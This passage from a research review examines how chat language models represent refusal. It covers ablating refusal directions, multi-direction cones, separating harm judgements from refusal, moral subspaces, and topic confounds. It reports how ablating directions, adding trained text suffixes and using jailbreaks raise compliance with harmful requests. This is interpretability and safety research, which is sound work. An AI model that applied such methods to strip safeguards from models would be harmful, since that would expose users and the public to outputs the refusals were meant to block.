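cos(x, λ) = cos(x_abl(μ), λ)  and  cos(x, μ) = cos(x_abl(λ), μ)

where x_abl(μ) is the activation the model produces when it runs with μ ablated. Because the comparison covers many layers, it detects indirect effects as well as direct ones. They added a term to the error that penalizes any difference between the two sides of each equation. Then they searched for directions one after another, requiring each to be independent of the difference in means and of every direction already found.

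This search found several directions that, when ablated, raised compliance well above what ablating random vectors achieved, though directions found later had weaker effects. Wollschläger and colleagues say this may be because each extra condition makes the search harder, or because the model has only a limited number of independent directions. When they ablated the directions together in Gemma 2 2B, compliance rose with each one added. Ablating four had more effect than ablating the difference in means, and the gains shrank after that. Ablating differences in means from several layers together did no better than ablating one. Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal arises from several functionally distinct mechanisms. They also cite concurrent work by Pan and colleagues (2025), who found several independent refusal directions by studying how safety training shifts activations.

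The results fit better with several signals that add up towards a threshold than with several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal alone. If each mechanism were sufficient, the model would keep refusing until all of them were disabled. But ablating just the difference in means gets most harmful requests answered.

Accumulation is also what a single readout predicts. In the four-direction example, ablating b1 leaves a score of 0.75s, ablating b2 as well leaves 0.5s, and ablating all four leaves zero. Differences in means from different layers would not accumulate if they were nearly parallel, because the first ablation would already have removed most of what they share. Like the two signals in the earlier example, the four directions would also count as representationally independent, provided that no later layer mixes them and most of the activation has nothing to do with refusal. (Otherwise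 ablating b1 would noticeably shorten the activation, which raises its cosine with b2.)

The test also can't detect every interaction between directions. Wollschläger and colleagues imposed the penalty only on the first 90 per cent of layers, because applying it too close to the output restricted what the model could say. Signals that produce the same refusal must converge somewhere, and the final layers are an obvious place. Even in the earlier layers, the test tracks only the directions being compared, so it would miss two of them feeding into a third.

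### Effective directions at right angles to the difference in means

The four-direction example cannot explain why Wollschläger and colleagues found effective directions perpendicular to the difference in means. If harmless prompts have activations near zero, the difference in means in the example is w itself. Each of the four directions lies at 60 degrees to w, and a direction perpendicular to w would have no effect. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found must also be nearly perpendicular to the difference in means, since ablating it would otherwise change the readings along them.

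Using zero as the reference point could explain these directions. If b is perpendicular to the difference in means, harmful and harmless prompts have the same average component along b, at least at the layer and token where the experimenters measured it. Marshall and colleagues' argument implies that this shared average need not be zero. If it is not, setting the component along b to zero shifts both kinds of prompt by the same amount on average.

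Suppose that r is the difference-in-means direction, the model's readout is 0.8r + 0.6b, and the model refuses any prompt that scores 5 or more on that readout. All prompts have a component of 5 along b.

| Prompt | Along r | Along b | Score | Score after ablating r | Score after ablating b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Ablating b makes the model answer the harmful prompt as well as the harmless one. Adding 5 units of b to the harmless prompt raises its score to 6, so the model refuses it. In this example b passes both of the usual tests, and ablating it does not change the component along r. But b carries no information about whether a prompt is harmful. Ablating b has the same effect as raising the threshold for refusal by 3.

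Marshall and colleagues' affine edit, which returns a component to its usual value on harmless prompts, would show whether a direction carries information about the request. The edit lowers the harmful prompt's score to 3 when applied to r, but changes nothing when applied to b, so the model still refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues suppress refusal by ablating a direction to zero or by subtracting it, and neither method can make this distinction. Repeating their experiment with the affine edit would show how many of the independent directions carry information about the request.

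The reference point may not account for all of the effect, because Wollschläger and colleagues ablated directions at every layer and token. A direction along which harmful and harmless prompts have equal averages in one place may separate them in another. They also tested whether text alone can move activations along an independent direction. They trained strings of text, added after harmful prompts, both to get a compliant reply and to weaken the first independent direction. The strings greatly reduced that direction's presence in the activations, and the model complied 36 per cent of the time, about as often as when the direction was ablated.

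So at least some inputs can move the model's activations along this direction. But the strings were also trained directly to make the model comply, and they may have done so through other mechanisms. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary requests differ along this direction in a way that affects whether the model refuses.

Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that training all their directions on the same target replies may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The models generated these replies with the difference in means ablated or added, so the search favoured directions that reproduce the effects of the difference in means. The researchers add that the search may have missed other regions of activation space that control refusal.

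### Tests by other researchers

*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* includes a partial replication on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and compares Wollschläger and colleagues' cones with another way of finding several directions. That method trains a nonlinear classifier to distinguish activations on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones, then takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models carried out after one, three or five directions were ablated together.

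| Model | Difference in means | Cone: 1, 3, 5 directions | Classifier: 1, 3, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.67, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.77, 0.75, 0.96 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.80 | 0.76, 0.78, 0.79 | 0.73, 0.72, 0.94 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.51 | 0.52, 0.56, 0.56 | 0.52, 0.83, 0.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | 0.23, 0.28, 0.34 | 0.20, 0.62, 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.06 | not tested | 0.06, 0.17, 0.19 |

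Using five cone directions instead of one added between 0.03 and 0.11. We would expect gains this small if there were a single readout, because the first trained direction should already lie close to it. However, the cones may have been at a disadvantage in Qwen3 because they were trained with written reasoning switched off.

The classifier's directions are better evidence that one direction is not enough. Ablating random directions in Qwen3 8B did nothing, but ablating five of the classifier's directions instead of one raised the share from 0.20 to 0.73. When added, the main direction made the model refuse harmless requests, the next produced some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the other three had no clear effect. The directions therefore lack monotonic scaling and do not form a concept cone. The paper does not establish whether the mismatch reflects the real geometry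 or a mistake in the implementation.

The very low figure for a single direction in Qwen3 8B may also depend on which direction is ablated. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated one taken from the end of the prompt, the model's average compliance score was 0.60. The prompts and scoring differed, but part of the apparent need for more dimensions may come from a poor estimate of the first direction.

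A more direct test is to count the directions needed to control refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control it reliably. Each dimension up to that number should strengthen both addition and ablation, and further dimensions should add little. This differs from the dimension of a cone, which counts how many perpendicular directions can control the behaviour. In the four-direction example, the cone has four dimensions but the steering dimensionality is one, because w alone gives full control.

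Wang and colleagues tested one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using three ways of extracting directions from the differences between harmful and harmless prompts. One dimension was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both models. All three methods gave an effective direction in Qwen and two did in Llama, which the researchers interpret as support for several distinct directions. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, because one method averages the differences and another finds the direction that best fits them all, and these two directions will nearly coincide if the differences share a large component.

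However, when Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything, including harmless questions, ablating the directions for harmful requests did little to stop the refusals. Joad and colleagues similarly found that some refusals for reasons other than safety persisted after they ablated a safety direction. Wang and colleagues then extracted new directions by contrasting refusals of harmless questions with helpful answers to the same questions, but even five dimensions did not give reliable control. Ablation reduced refusals in Qwen but damaged the text, and it was ineffective in Llama in every setting.

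They conclude that this general kind of refusal has a much richer geometry. However, ablation in Llama also failed on plain harmful requests, for which they had already shown that a single direction works. The new directions came from the last token of a finished reply, after the model had refused or answered, so these directions may reflect the text of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. The failure of ablation with five of them is therefore weak evidence that the decision depends on more than five.

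## Is refusing separate from judging a request harmful?

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. A direction estimated from harmful and harmless prompts therefore mixes the judgement that a request is harmful with the decision to decline it. Suppose the judgement adds a unit vector h to the activation, refusal adds a perpendicular unit vector r, and everything else averages out. If a model refuses 95 per cent of the harmful prompts, as Llama-3 8B did, and none of the harmless ones, the difference in means is h + 0.95r, which lies almost halfway between h and r.

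Experimenters can separate h from r by using the prompts where the model's behaviour doesn't match the harmfulness of the request.

| Contrast | Difference in means |
|---|---|
| Harmful minus harmless, with 95 per cent of harmful prompts refused | h + 0.95r |
| Refused harmful minus answered harmful | r |
| Refused harmless minus answered harmless | r |
| Answered harmful minus answered harmless | h |

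*ALTSTEER* (2026), which presents a method for steering models towards safe alternatives instead of flat refusals, contrasts harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. This removes h only if the harm signal is equally strong in both groups, and it is probably weaker for the prompts the model answers. If the signal for those prompts averaged 0.6 of the signal for refused prompts, the estimated refusal direction would be r + 0.4h, about 22 degrees from r.

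Harm and refusal can look like one feature or two in the same model, depending on the choice of prompts and tokens. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B. Their cosine similarity was 0.977 at the last token of the request, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the two contrasts sharing much of their material. It was 0.49 during the model's written reasoning, and 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction taken later.

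### Harm at the end of the request, refusal just after it

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a position in the prompt where models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They had noticed that models refuse harmful prompts much less often without the template tokens that close the user's turn, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

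At each position they located two groups of activations, one from harmful prompts that the model refused and one from harmless prompts that it answered. They then checked which group the exceptions fell nearer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful prompts that the model answered lay nearer to the harmful group, and harmless prompts that it refused lay nearer to the harmless group. At the end of the whole prompt, this pattern reversed, and activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse or answer.

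*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another explanation for the grouping at the final token. The model may answer some harmful requests because it misjudges them as harmless, so the activations there would match its behaviour even if they encoded only judged harm. A few tokens earlier, the activations correctly group these requests with other harmful ones, which counts against this explanation, but the model could revise its judgement by the final token.

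Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means at the end of the instruction as a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. This is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because the two directions come from different tokens, and a model could represent the same variable along different directions at different tokens. *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine also varies with depth in Llama-3.1-8B, and that the two directions diverge most in the late layers.

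### The reply-inversion test

Steering harmless instructions along either direction makes the models refuse, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce different words. They showed the model a user's request and asked whether it could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The table shows the typical answers.

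| Request | Answer without steering | Intervention | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request, whereas the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal and leaves the judgement unchanged. The claim about the harmfulness direction is well supported, since moving the model either way along it shifts the answer to match.

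The second half is less secure because of the last row. If the refusal direction left the judgement alone, the model would still answer "Certainly" about a harmful request. It answers "No" instead, so the direction apparently promotes that word whatever the request. The unchanged "No" on harmless requests is therefore weak evidence that the judgement stayed the same, since the push towards "No" could have hidden a shift towards harm. Neutral answers, such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would remove this ambiguity. Even so, the two directions have opposite effects on the same answer, which is hard to explain if they are two estimates of one signal.

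A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary raised the related objection that "No" answers the question, whereas a true refusal would decline to answer it. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may work at a shallow level, by eliciting words that convey refusal in context. The researcher added that, without the instruction to choose between two words, a steered model might sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No". It is therefore unclear whether these models represent the act of declining or only the words that usually express it.

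Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness half of the test on newer models. Adding the harm direction reversed 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which compared the harm direction with random directions at the same strength, the harm direction reversed no replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence from this repetition therefore comes from Qwen alone.

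Zhao and colleagues also found that with some jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's refusals, the activation at the final token moved away from the refused group while the harm reading at the end of the instruction stayed high. Further training that made models accept harmful instructions also had little effect on the harm reading. A detector built on that reading in Qwen2 correctly classified 75 per cent of jailbreaks that rely on persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. These results are better evidence of separation than the angle between directions, because the harm reading stayed mostly the same when behaviour changed. But the harm reading might also have persisted because refusal never depended on it.

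### Do harm features drive refusal features?

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that dependence in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the sparse-autoencoder features whose directions were closest to the refusal direction in each layer, and kept those with the largest estimated effect on how the model opened its reply. They treated the features selected for all seven categories (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and those selected for only some categories as harm features.

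Suppressing the shared features stopped refusals more effectively than suppressing the category-specific ones, even when the specific features came from the category being tested. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone did little. Yeo and colleagues then suppressed the harm features and measured how the refusal features responded at the closing template tokens, where the refusal features are most active. They also compared successful jailbreaks with plainly harmful versions of the same requests, which the model refused.

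| Measurement | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features when harm features are suppressed | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features when random features are suppressed | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of opening with "I", harm features suppressed | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Same drop, random features suppressed | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Fall in refusal features under successful jailbreaks | 73% | 40% |
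| Fall in harm features under successful jailbreaks | 49% | 10% |

The first rows suggest that harm features contribute to refusal features. In Llama, jailbreaks reduced refusal features but barely changed harm features, which matches Zhao and colleagues' account. In Gemma, harm features also fell by half, so some jailbreaks may work on that model by making the request look less harmful.

A classifier experiment also supports separating refusal from judgments of harm. Yeo and colleagues trained one classifier on whole activations and another on the refusal features alone, using ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. They then tested both on disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered. In Llama, the whole-activation classifier labelled 97 per cent of these as harmful, while the refusal-feature classifier labelled 66 per cent as harmless. The activations evidently still carried information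 about harm after the refusal features had weakened.

The labels are the weak point of this study. A feature that represents harm in general would be active in all seven categories, so Yeo and colleagues' rule would count it as a refusal feature. The rule only separates general features from category-specific ones, and every candidate had to resemble a refusal direction that was itself derived from harmful and harmless prompts. Machine-written descriptions of some shared features mention compliance and approval, which fits the refusal label, but Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions may be unfaithful.

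The effect of harm features on refusal features may also be smaller than the table suggests. The intervention reversed the sign of the harm features, a stronger change than setting them to zero. The random feature sets used as a control were a hundred times larger, but most sparse-autoencoder features are inactive on any given prompt, and rescaling an inactive feature changes nothing. A better control would use features that are active on the same prompt but unrelated to harm.

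### Three directions in a reasoning model

A model that reasons before it replies can judge a request first and reconsider it later. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* (2026) examined this in GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of the OpenAI model discussed above, by steering its activations and supplying altered reasoning. It identifies three separable directions: a harm vector that captures how harmful the request appears before any reasoning, a mismatch vector that represents whether the reasoning fits the prompt, and a conventional refusal vector.

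Steering with the harm vector changed the model's behaviour smoothly but reduced its general ability at high strength. The refusal vector separated the two classes of example best, but steering with it was unreliable and made the model deliberate endlessly. The mismatch vector changed how much the model relied on its own reasoning. Steering one way along it made the model comply almost at once, while steering the other way made it question its own reasoning in a loop.

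The study interprets refusal in this model as an interaction between an early impression of harm, the written reasoning, and a mechanism that determines whether the reasoning overrides the impression. The impression and the reasoning don't simply add together, because the effect of the reasoning depends on that mechanism. This interpretation resembles the nonlinear claim, but the steering results alone don't establish it. The model could still use the refusal direction even though steering with the refusal vector is unreliable, since the endless deliberation could result from pushing activations outside their normal range.

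Reblitz-Richardson also had trouble with single refusal directions, in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4 per cent of refusals, and ablating one taken from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. A third direction, averaged over the reasoning, stopped most refusals only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues had more success with the same model, reaching average compliance scores above 0.5. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so it is hard to say how much their findings about the model itself conflict.

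In GPT-OSS-20B, the content of the reasoning strongly affected whether the model refused. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that harmless requests were harmful, the model refused all seven it was given. Reasoning that argued the opposite turned six of ten refusals into compliance, and five of ten when the test was repeated. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that this model's early assessment of a request does not determine whether it refuses. *How Models Say No* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports that a clear signal distinguishes harmful from harmless content by layer 7 of the model's 24 layers, well before the model commits to refusing.

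### Does refusal depend on moral judgement more broadly?

People morally condemn dishonest and unfair requests as well as harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of a model's moral knowledge affects refusal. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B, from the research institute Ai2, which has released versions of the model from many stages of training.

To find activations related to morality, Reblitz-Richardson first estimated the difference in mean activations between morally loaded and morally neutral text in each of three datasets (everyday stories, fables, and short statements about conduct). The three resulting directions were distinct, and together they span what the paper calls the moral subspace. For the main experiment, Reblitz-Richardson built a larger subspace from the 16 principal directions along which activations for matched moral and neutral texts differed.

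The second step defined two measurements at the decision token, a template token just before the model's reply. These were the strength of the refusal direction and the strength of a moral-judgement direction. The moral-judgement direction was estimated by contrasting activations before the model approved of something with activations before it disapproved.

Activations vary in surprisingly few dimensions at this token. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

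(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal axis. If the variance were spread equally over 15 axes and absent elsewhere, the ratio would be 15. At the decision token it was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, although the activations have thousands of entries. Within the text of the prompt, the ratio ranged from about 27 to 97 in the first three models.

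The ratio of 8 to 15 describes everything that varies at that token, including information unrelated to refusal, so it isn't a count of the dimensions refusal uses. A large share of refusal could still lie along one axis. The low ratio does make angles there harder to interpret, because unrelated directions overlap more by chance when activations vary along few dimensions. In OLMo-3, the refusal and judgement directions had a cosine of 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random directions matched to the activations' variance was 0.41. This shows no detectable overlap, but by a rough calculation, about a third of unrelated pairs would be at least as close to perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the result as a sign of active separation, though one would expect it whether or not training had pushed the two directions apart.

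### Exchanging content between matched requests

Because angles settle so little, Reblitz-Richardson turned to an intervention. The experiment used pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite moral standing. In one illustrative pair, the first request asks for help with embezzling from an employer and the second for help with managing the employer's funds honestly. Patching means replacing activations from one run of a model with activations from another. Here, Reblitz-Richardson exchanged the content that feeds the decision token between the two requests and measured how far the refusal and judgement readings moved. A second exchange was confined to the first k directions of the moral subspace. The transfer is the ratio

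R(k) = change from exchanging k moral directions / change from exchanging everything

An R(k) near 1 for refusal means that the moral subspace contains nearly all the information about the request that affects the refusal reading, while a value near 0 means that information lies elsewhere.

| Moral directions exchanged | Transfer to judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
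| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Exchanging only a separately estimated harm direction gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33. Exchanging random directions had almost no effect on judgement or refusal. As more moral directions were exchanged, the effect on judgement kept growing, while the effect on refusal levelled off near that of the harm direction alone. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on perceived harm and depends little on the other moral content the model uses for judgement.

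The sample is too small for a firm conclusion. The refusal figures come from 42 pairs, an original 23 and a later 19 that showed a similar pattern but were inconclusive on their own. The 95 per cent interval for refusal at 16 directions runs from 0.13 to 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson gives an interval for the gap between judgement and refusal only in a related comparison, where the gap was 0.21 and the interval, from −0.07 to 0.39, included zero. By the study plan's estimate, resolving the question would take about 140 pairs.

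Even the point estimates support a narrower claim than "refusal depends on harm". One harm direction accounts for about a third of the effect of a full exchange on the refusal reading, and the 16 moral directions account for about a quarter. Most of the effect therefore comes from neither. The rest could come from information about harm that a single direction misses, or from differences in subject and wording between the paired requests. Removing the harm direction from the moral subspace also left about half of the subspace's effect on refusal. That remainder was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, but some moral content besides harm may also affect refusal.

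Another limitation is that OLMo-3 rarely refused these requests. In a graded series, it refused only about 17 per cent of the most harmful ones. The experiment therefore measured movement along a refusal direction in a model that mostly answered, and the result might differ for requests near the point where the model switches between answering and refusing.

### Llama uses broader moral content

Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. Exchanging content at layer 16 could raise the refusal reading but not reliably lower it, whereas exchanges at layers 8 to 14 could lower it. Reblitz-Richardson infers that whether the model refuses is already determined by layer 16, and made the comparison at layer 12. There, the moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone transferred 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Refusal in Llama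 thus appears to depend on moral content well beyond harm, which would also fit Llama's loss of moral judgement when its refusal direction is ablated.

Comparing 0.24 with 0.85 overstates the contrast between the two models, because those figures come from different layers. At layer 12, the transfers in OLMo-3 were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. The gap between them, which is the basis for saying that OLMo-3 ignores most moral content, is therefore 0.10 at that layer rather than 0.42. The models still differ greatly in their overall level of transfer, which could mean that Llama relies more on the moral subspace for both decisions.

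It is also uncertain whether the extra content in Llama is moral. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the moral directions that drive refusal only represent harm. Four directions estimated from harm captured 0.21 of them, while four estimated from positive and negative sentiment captured 0.24. This is evidence against a pure harm signal, but the moral directions overlap with sentiment as much as with harm, so refusal in Llama might depend partly on a general representation of good and bad.

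Qwen2.5-7B fell between the other two models. Its transfer to refusal was 0.54, against 0.38 for the harm direction alone, and with only 19 pairs, the gap between transfer to refusal and transfer to judgement was not distinguishable from zero. Because the three models gave three different results, a single account of the link between harm and refusal is unlikely to fit every chat model.

### Does refusal begin before chat training?

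Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), which produces a base model, and then train it further to converse. Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's moral directions form early in pretraining and stop changing by its end. The first round of chat training rotated them by about 40 degrees, and they were stable after that. The refusal direction had a much weaker precursor. A direction estimated from harmful and harmless requests in the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. The two are somewhat related, since 0.155 is about twice the 95th percentile for random directions matched to the activations' variance (0.070). The precursor was stable over late pretraining but did not move closer to the eventual refusal direction.

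This seems to conflict with *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, in which Kissane and colleagues (2024) found that base models also refuse some harmful requests and that refusal directions transfer between base and chat models. If chat training mostly strengthens an existing mechanism, the refusal directions before and after chat training should be similar.

Both findings can hold, partly because a direction from the base model can steer the chat model even at a large angle to the chat model's own direction. Suppose a chat model's decision depends on its activation along a unit direction g, and a unit direction p from the base model has a cosine of 0.155 with g. Adding p raises the activation along g by 0.155 times the amount added, so steering with p should work, though it takes about six and a half times the strength needed with g. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports a similar pattern. Directions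 from late in pretraining steered the chat model modestly in the expected way, and directions from any stage after pretraining steered it much more strongly.

Ablation is a harder test of transfer. Removing p from an activation that lies along g leaves about 98 per cent (1 − 0.155²) of its component along g. If a single direction controls refusal, then where ablation transfers between a base model and its chat version, their directions must overlap more than OLMo-3's precursor and refusal directions do. This overlap may vary between models, depending on how many examples of assistants declining requests their pretraining data contained.

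The low cosine may also understate the continuity in OLMo-3 itself, because harm and refusal are confounded. A base model that seldom refuses has nearly the same refusal rate on harmful and harmless requests, so a contrast between them gives mostly h and very little r. Comparing that contrast with the chat model's refusal direction partly compares harm with refusal. Reblitz-Richardson also took both directions at a template token that was probably rare in the base model's training data, which adds to the problem. A fairer comparison would estimate the base model's direction from harmful requests that it refuses and harmful requests that it answers, in a format common in its training data.

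## Do different topics and reasons for refusing have different directions?

Two refusal directions can differ just because the prompts used to find them cover different topics, as in the earlier example of two experimenters. Researchers therefore have to control for topic before they can tell whether refusals for different reasons have different directions.

### How topic enters a difference in means

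Suppose that refusing adds a unit vector r to the activation, and that a topic such as weapons adds a perpendicular unit vector t. If 60 per cent of the refused prompts and 5 per cent of the answered ones concern weapons, the difference in means is

(r + 0.60t) − 0.05t = r + 0.55t

which is 29 degrees away from r.

The problem grows when researchers compare two kinds of refusal. Suppose one set of refused prompts is entirely about weapons (t), another is entirely about fraud (u), and the model refuses both in exactly the same way (r). Both estimates use the same answered prompts, which have their own content (b). If all these vectors are perpendicular and have length one, the estimates are r + t − b and r + u − b, and their cosine is only 0.67, an angle of 48 degrees. If the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common, the cosine would still be 0.33, because both estimates contain −b. A moderate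 cosine is therefore weak evidence of whether two refusals share a mechanism.

Matched prompts reduce the problem by giving each refused prompt an answered partner on the same subject and in the same form, so that topic and baseline cancel. They can't cancel completely, because something about the refused prompt has to trigger the refusal. Alternatively, researchers can draw the refused prompts from many subjects, so that no single one contributes much. With N unrelated topics in equal shares, the topic part of the estimate has length 1/√N. Going from one topic to 11 would reduce the angle between the estimate and r from 45 degrees to 17. But mixing topics doesn't remove b or anything else that all the refused prompts share.

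### Eleven sets of prompts

Joad and colleagues made the widest comparison, using 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Six sets concern safety or policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests that exceed a text model's abilities or treat it as a person, and two contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. The last set comes from XSTest, a benchmark for false refusals. For each set, they subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts that a model should decline. The table shows some of the cosines between the resulting directions in Gemma 2 9B.

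| | Hate speech | Help with crime | False refusal (XSTest) | Unsupported | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core safety | 0.695 | 0.734 | 0.632 | 0.297 | 0.127 |
| Hate speech | | 0.917 | 0.609 | 0.499 | 0.415 |
| Help with crime | | | 0.715 | 0.480 | 0.402 |
| False refusal (XSTest) | | | | 0.099 | −0.062 |
| Unsupported | | | | | 0.627 |

Sampling noise does not explain the low values. Directions from repeated samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Overlap between samples slightly inflates this figure for the small categories, since two samples of 32 from the 50 hate-speech prompts must share at least 14, but the cosines were about as high for the larger categories. The directions differ because the prompt sets differ, but this result does not show which difference between the sets is responsible.

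Some of the differences between directions may come from the benchmarks. The sets from SorryBench and CoCoNot have no harmless prompts of their own, so Joad and colleagues borrowed some from WildGuardMix, which also supplied the core safety set. The SorryBench and CoCoNot directions therefore include any difference in style between those benchmarks and WildGuardMix. The direction from CoCoNot's own safety set is closer to the direction from CoCoNot's indeterminate requests (0.719) than to the one from WildGuardMix's core safety requests (0.663). Overall, though, the directions cluster by type of refusal rather than by benchmark.

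The false-refusal set is misleadingly named. It contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts, which the model refused, with similar harmless prompts, which it answered, so its direction is closer to a matched estimate of refusal on safety grounds. Joad and colleagues studied actual false refusals separately by comparing harmless prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the direction from refused harmful and answered harmless prompts. We would expect about 0.7 if harm and refusal were two perpendicular signals of equal strength. False refusals may therefore work differently from refusals of harmful prompts, as Maskey and colleagues concluded, or the estimate may mostly reflect the subjects that provoke false refusals.

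Joad and colleagues also checked whether topic could explain the angles between the directions. They had a language model label the topic of every prompt that should be refused, without showing it which set the prompt came from. The labels fell into 18 domains. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12 per cent of the prompts. Politics and law appeared in all 11 sets, and technology and health in 10 each. They conclude that topic alone cannot explain the differences in direction.

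This check is weaker than it sounds, because a difference in means depends on how common a topic is, not on whether it appears. Weapons could make up 2 per cent of one set and 40 per cent of another. The check also covers only the refused side of each contrast. A direct test would reweight the prompts so that every domain had the same share in every set, then recompute the cosines.

### Matched prompts bring the directions closer together

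*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals on safety grounds with refusals for lack of knowledge. It uses 213 groups of four matched prompts, and the prompts in each group share a topic and a sentence form. In one group, one prompt asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, which nobody can supply, and another asks for a named neighbour's number, which would invade her privacy. The two answerable prompts ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

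For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the activations on each answerable prompt from those on its refused partner, then averaged the differences to get a direction. The two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 across Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and a further-trained version of each. A second matched set, built from XSTest and tested on Qwen3.5 9B, gave 0.76. Each kind of refusal has its own answerable prompts, so no shared baseline inflates these figures.

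Two other things might raise the matched cosine. Son and colleagues report it at whichever layer it was highest. And in the phone-number example, both refused prompts name a person while both answerable ones name an institution, so the difference between people and institutions would enter both directions. Even so, the matched cosine in Gemma 2 9B is 0.71, well above the cosines of 0.13 to 0.31 that Joad and colleagues found between their core safety direction and four non-safety directions, using unmatched sets. The comparison is rough because the kinds of refusal differ somewhat, but it suggests that much of the spread among the 11 directions comes from subject and style.

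The two kinds of refusal still differ after matching. Son and colleagues found that a classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80 to 86 per cent of knowledge cases correctly, while one trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58 to 63 per cent of safety cases correctly, where guessing gives 50. They infer that safety refusals lie closer to what the two kinds share. The knowledge classifier may instead have learned an easy cue, such as an unfamiliar name, that safety prompts lack. It was about 96 per cent accurate on knowledge prompts, while the safety classifier was 82 to 86 per cent accurate on safety prompts.

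### Adding a direction changes the stated reason

If the 11 directions belonged to separate mechanisms, adding them might raise the refusal rate on different prompts. Joad and colleagues tested this on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92 per cent on both harmful and harmless prompts. Results were similar in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, except for the direction from incomplete requests. That direction raised the rates to only 65 and 70 per cent in Llama and had no clear effect in Qwen.

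Refusal rates near 100 per cent can hide differences between directions, and differences did appear at lower strengths. At three-fifths of the full strength, the safety directions made Gemma refuse 96 to 100 per cent of harmless prompts, while the four non-safety directions made it refuse 47 to 71 per cent. The non-safety directions needed roughly twice the strength for the same effect. A single readout along the direction for help with crime would produce this pattern, because every other direction would act in proportion to its cosine with that one. For the four non-safety directions those cosines are 0.40 to 0.57, so they would need 1.7 to 2.5 times the strength.

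The reason the model gave for refusing changed more clearly from one direction to another. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a steered model refused under every direction. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, it said it was not a person. With the direction from incomplete requests, it said it couldn't understand the question, and with the one from requests for professional advice, it added that it was not a lawyer.

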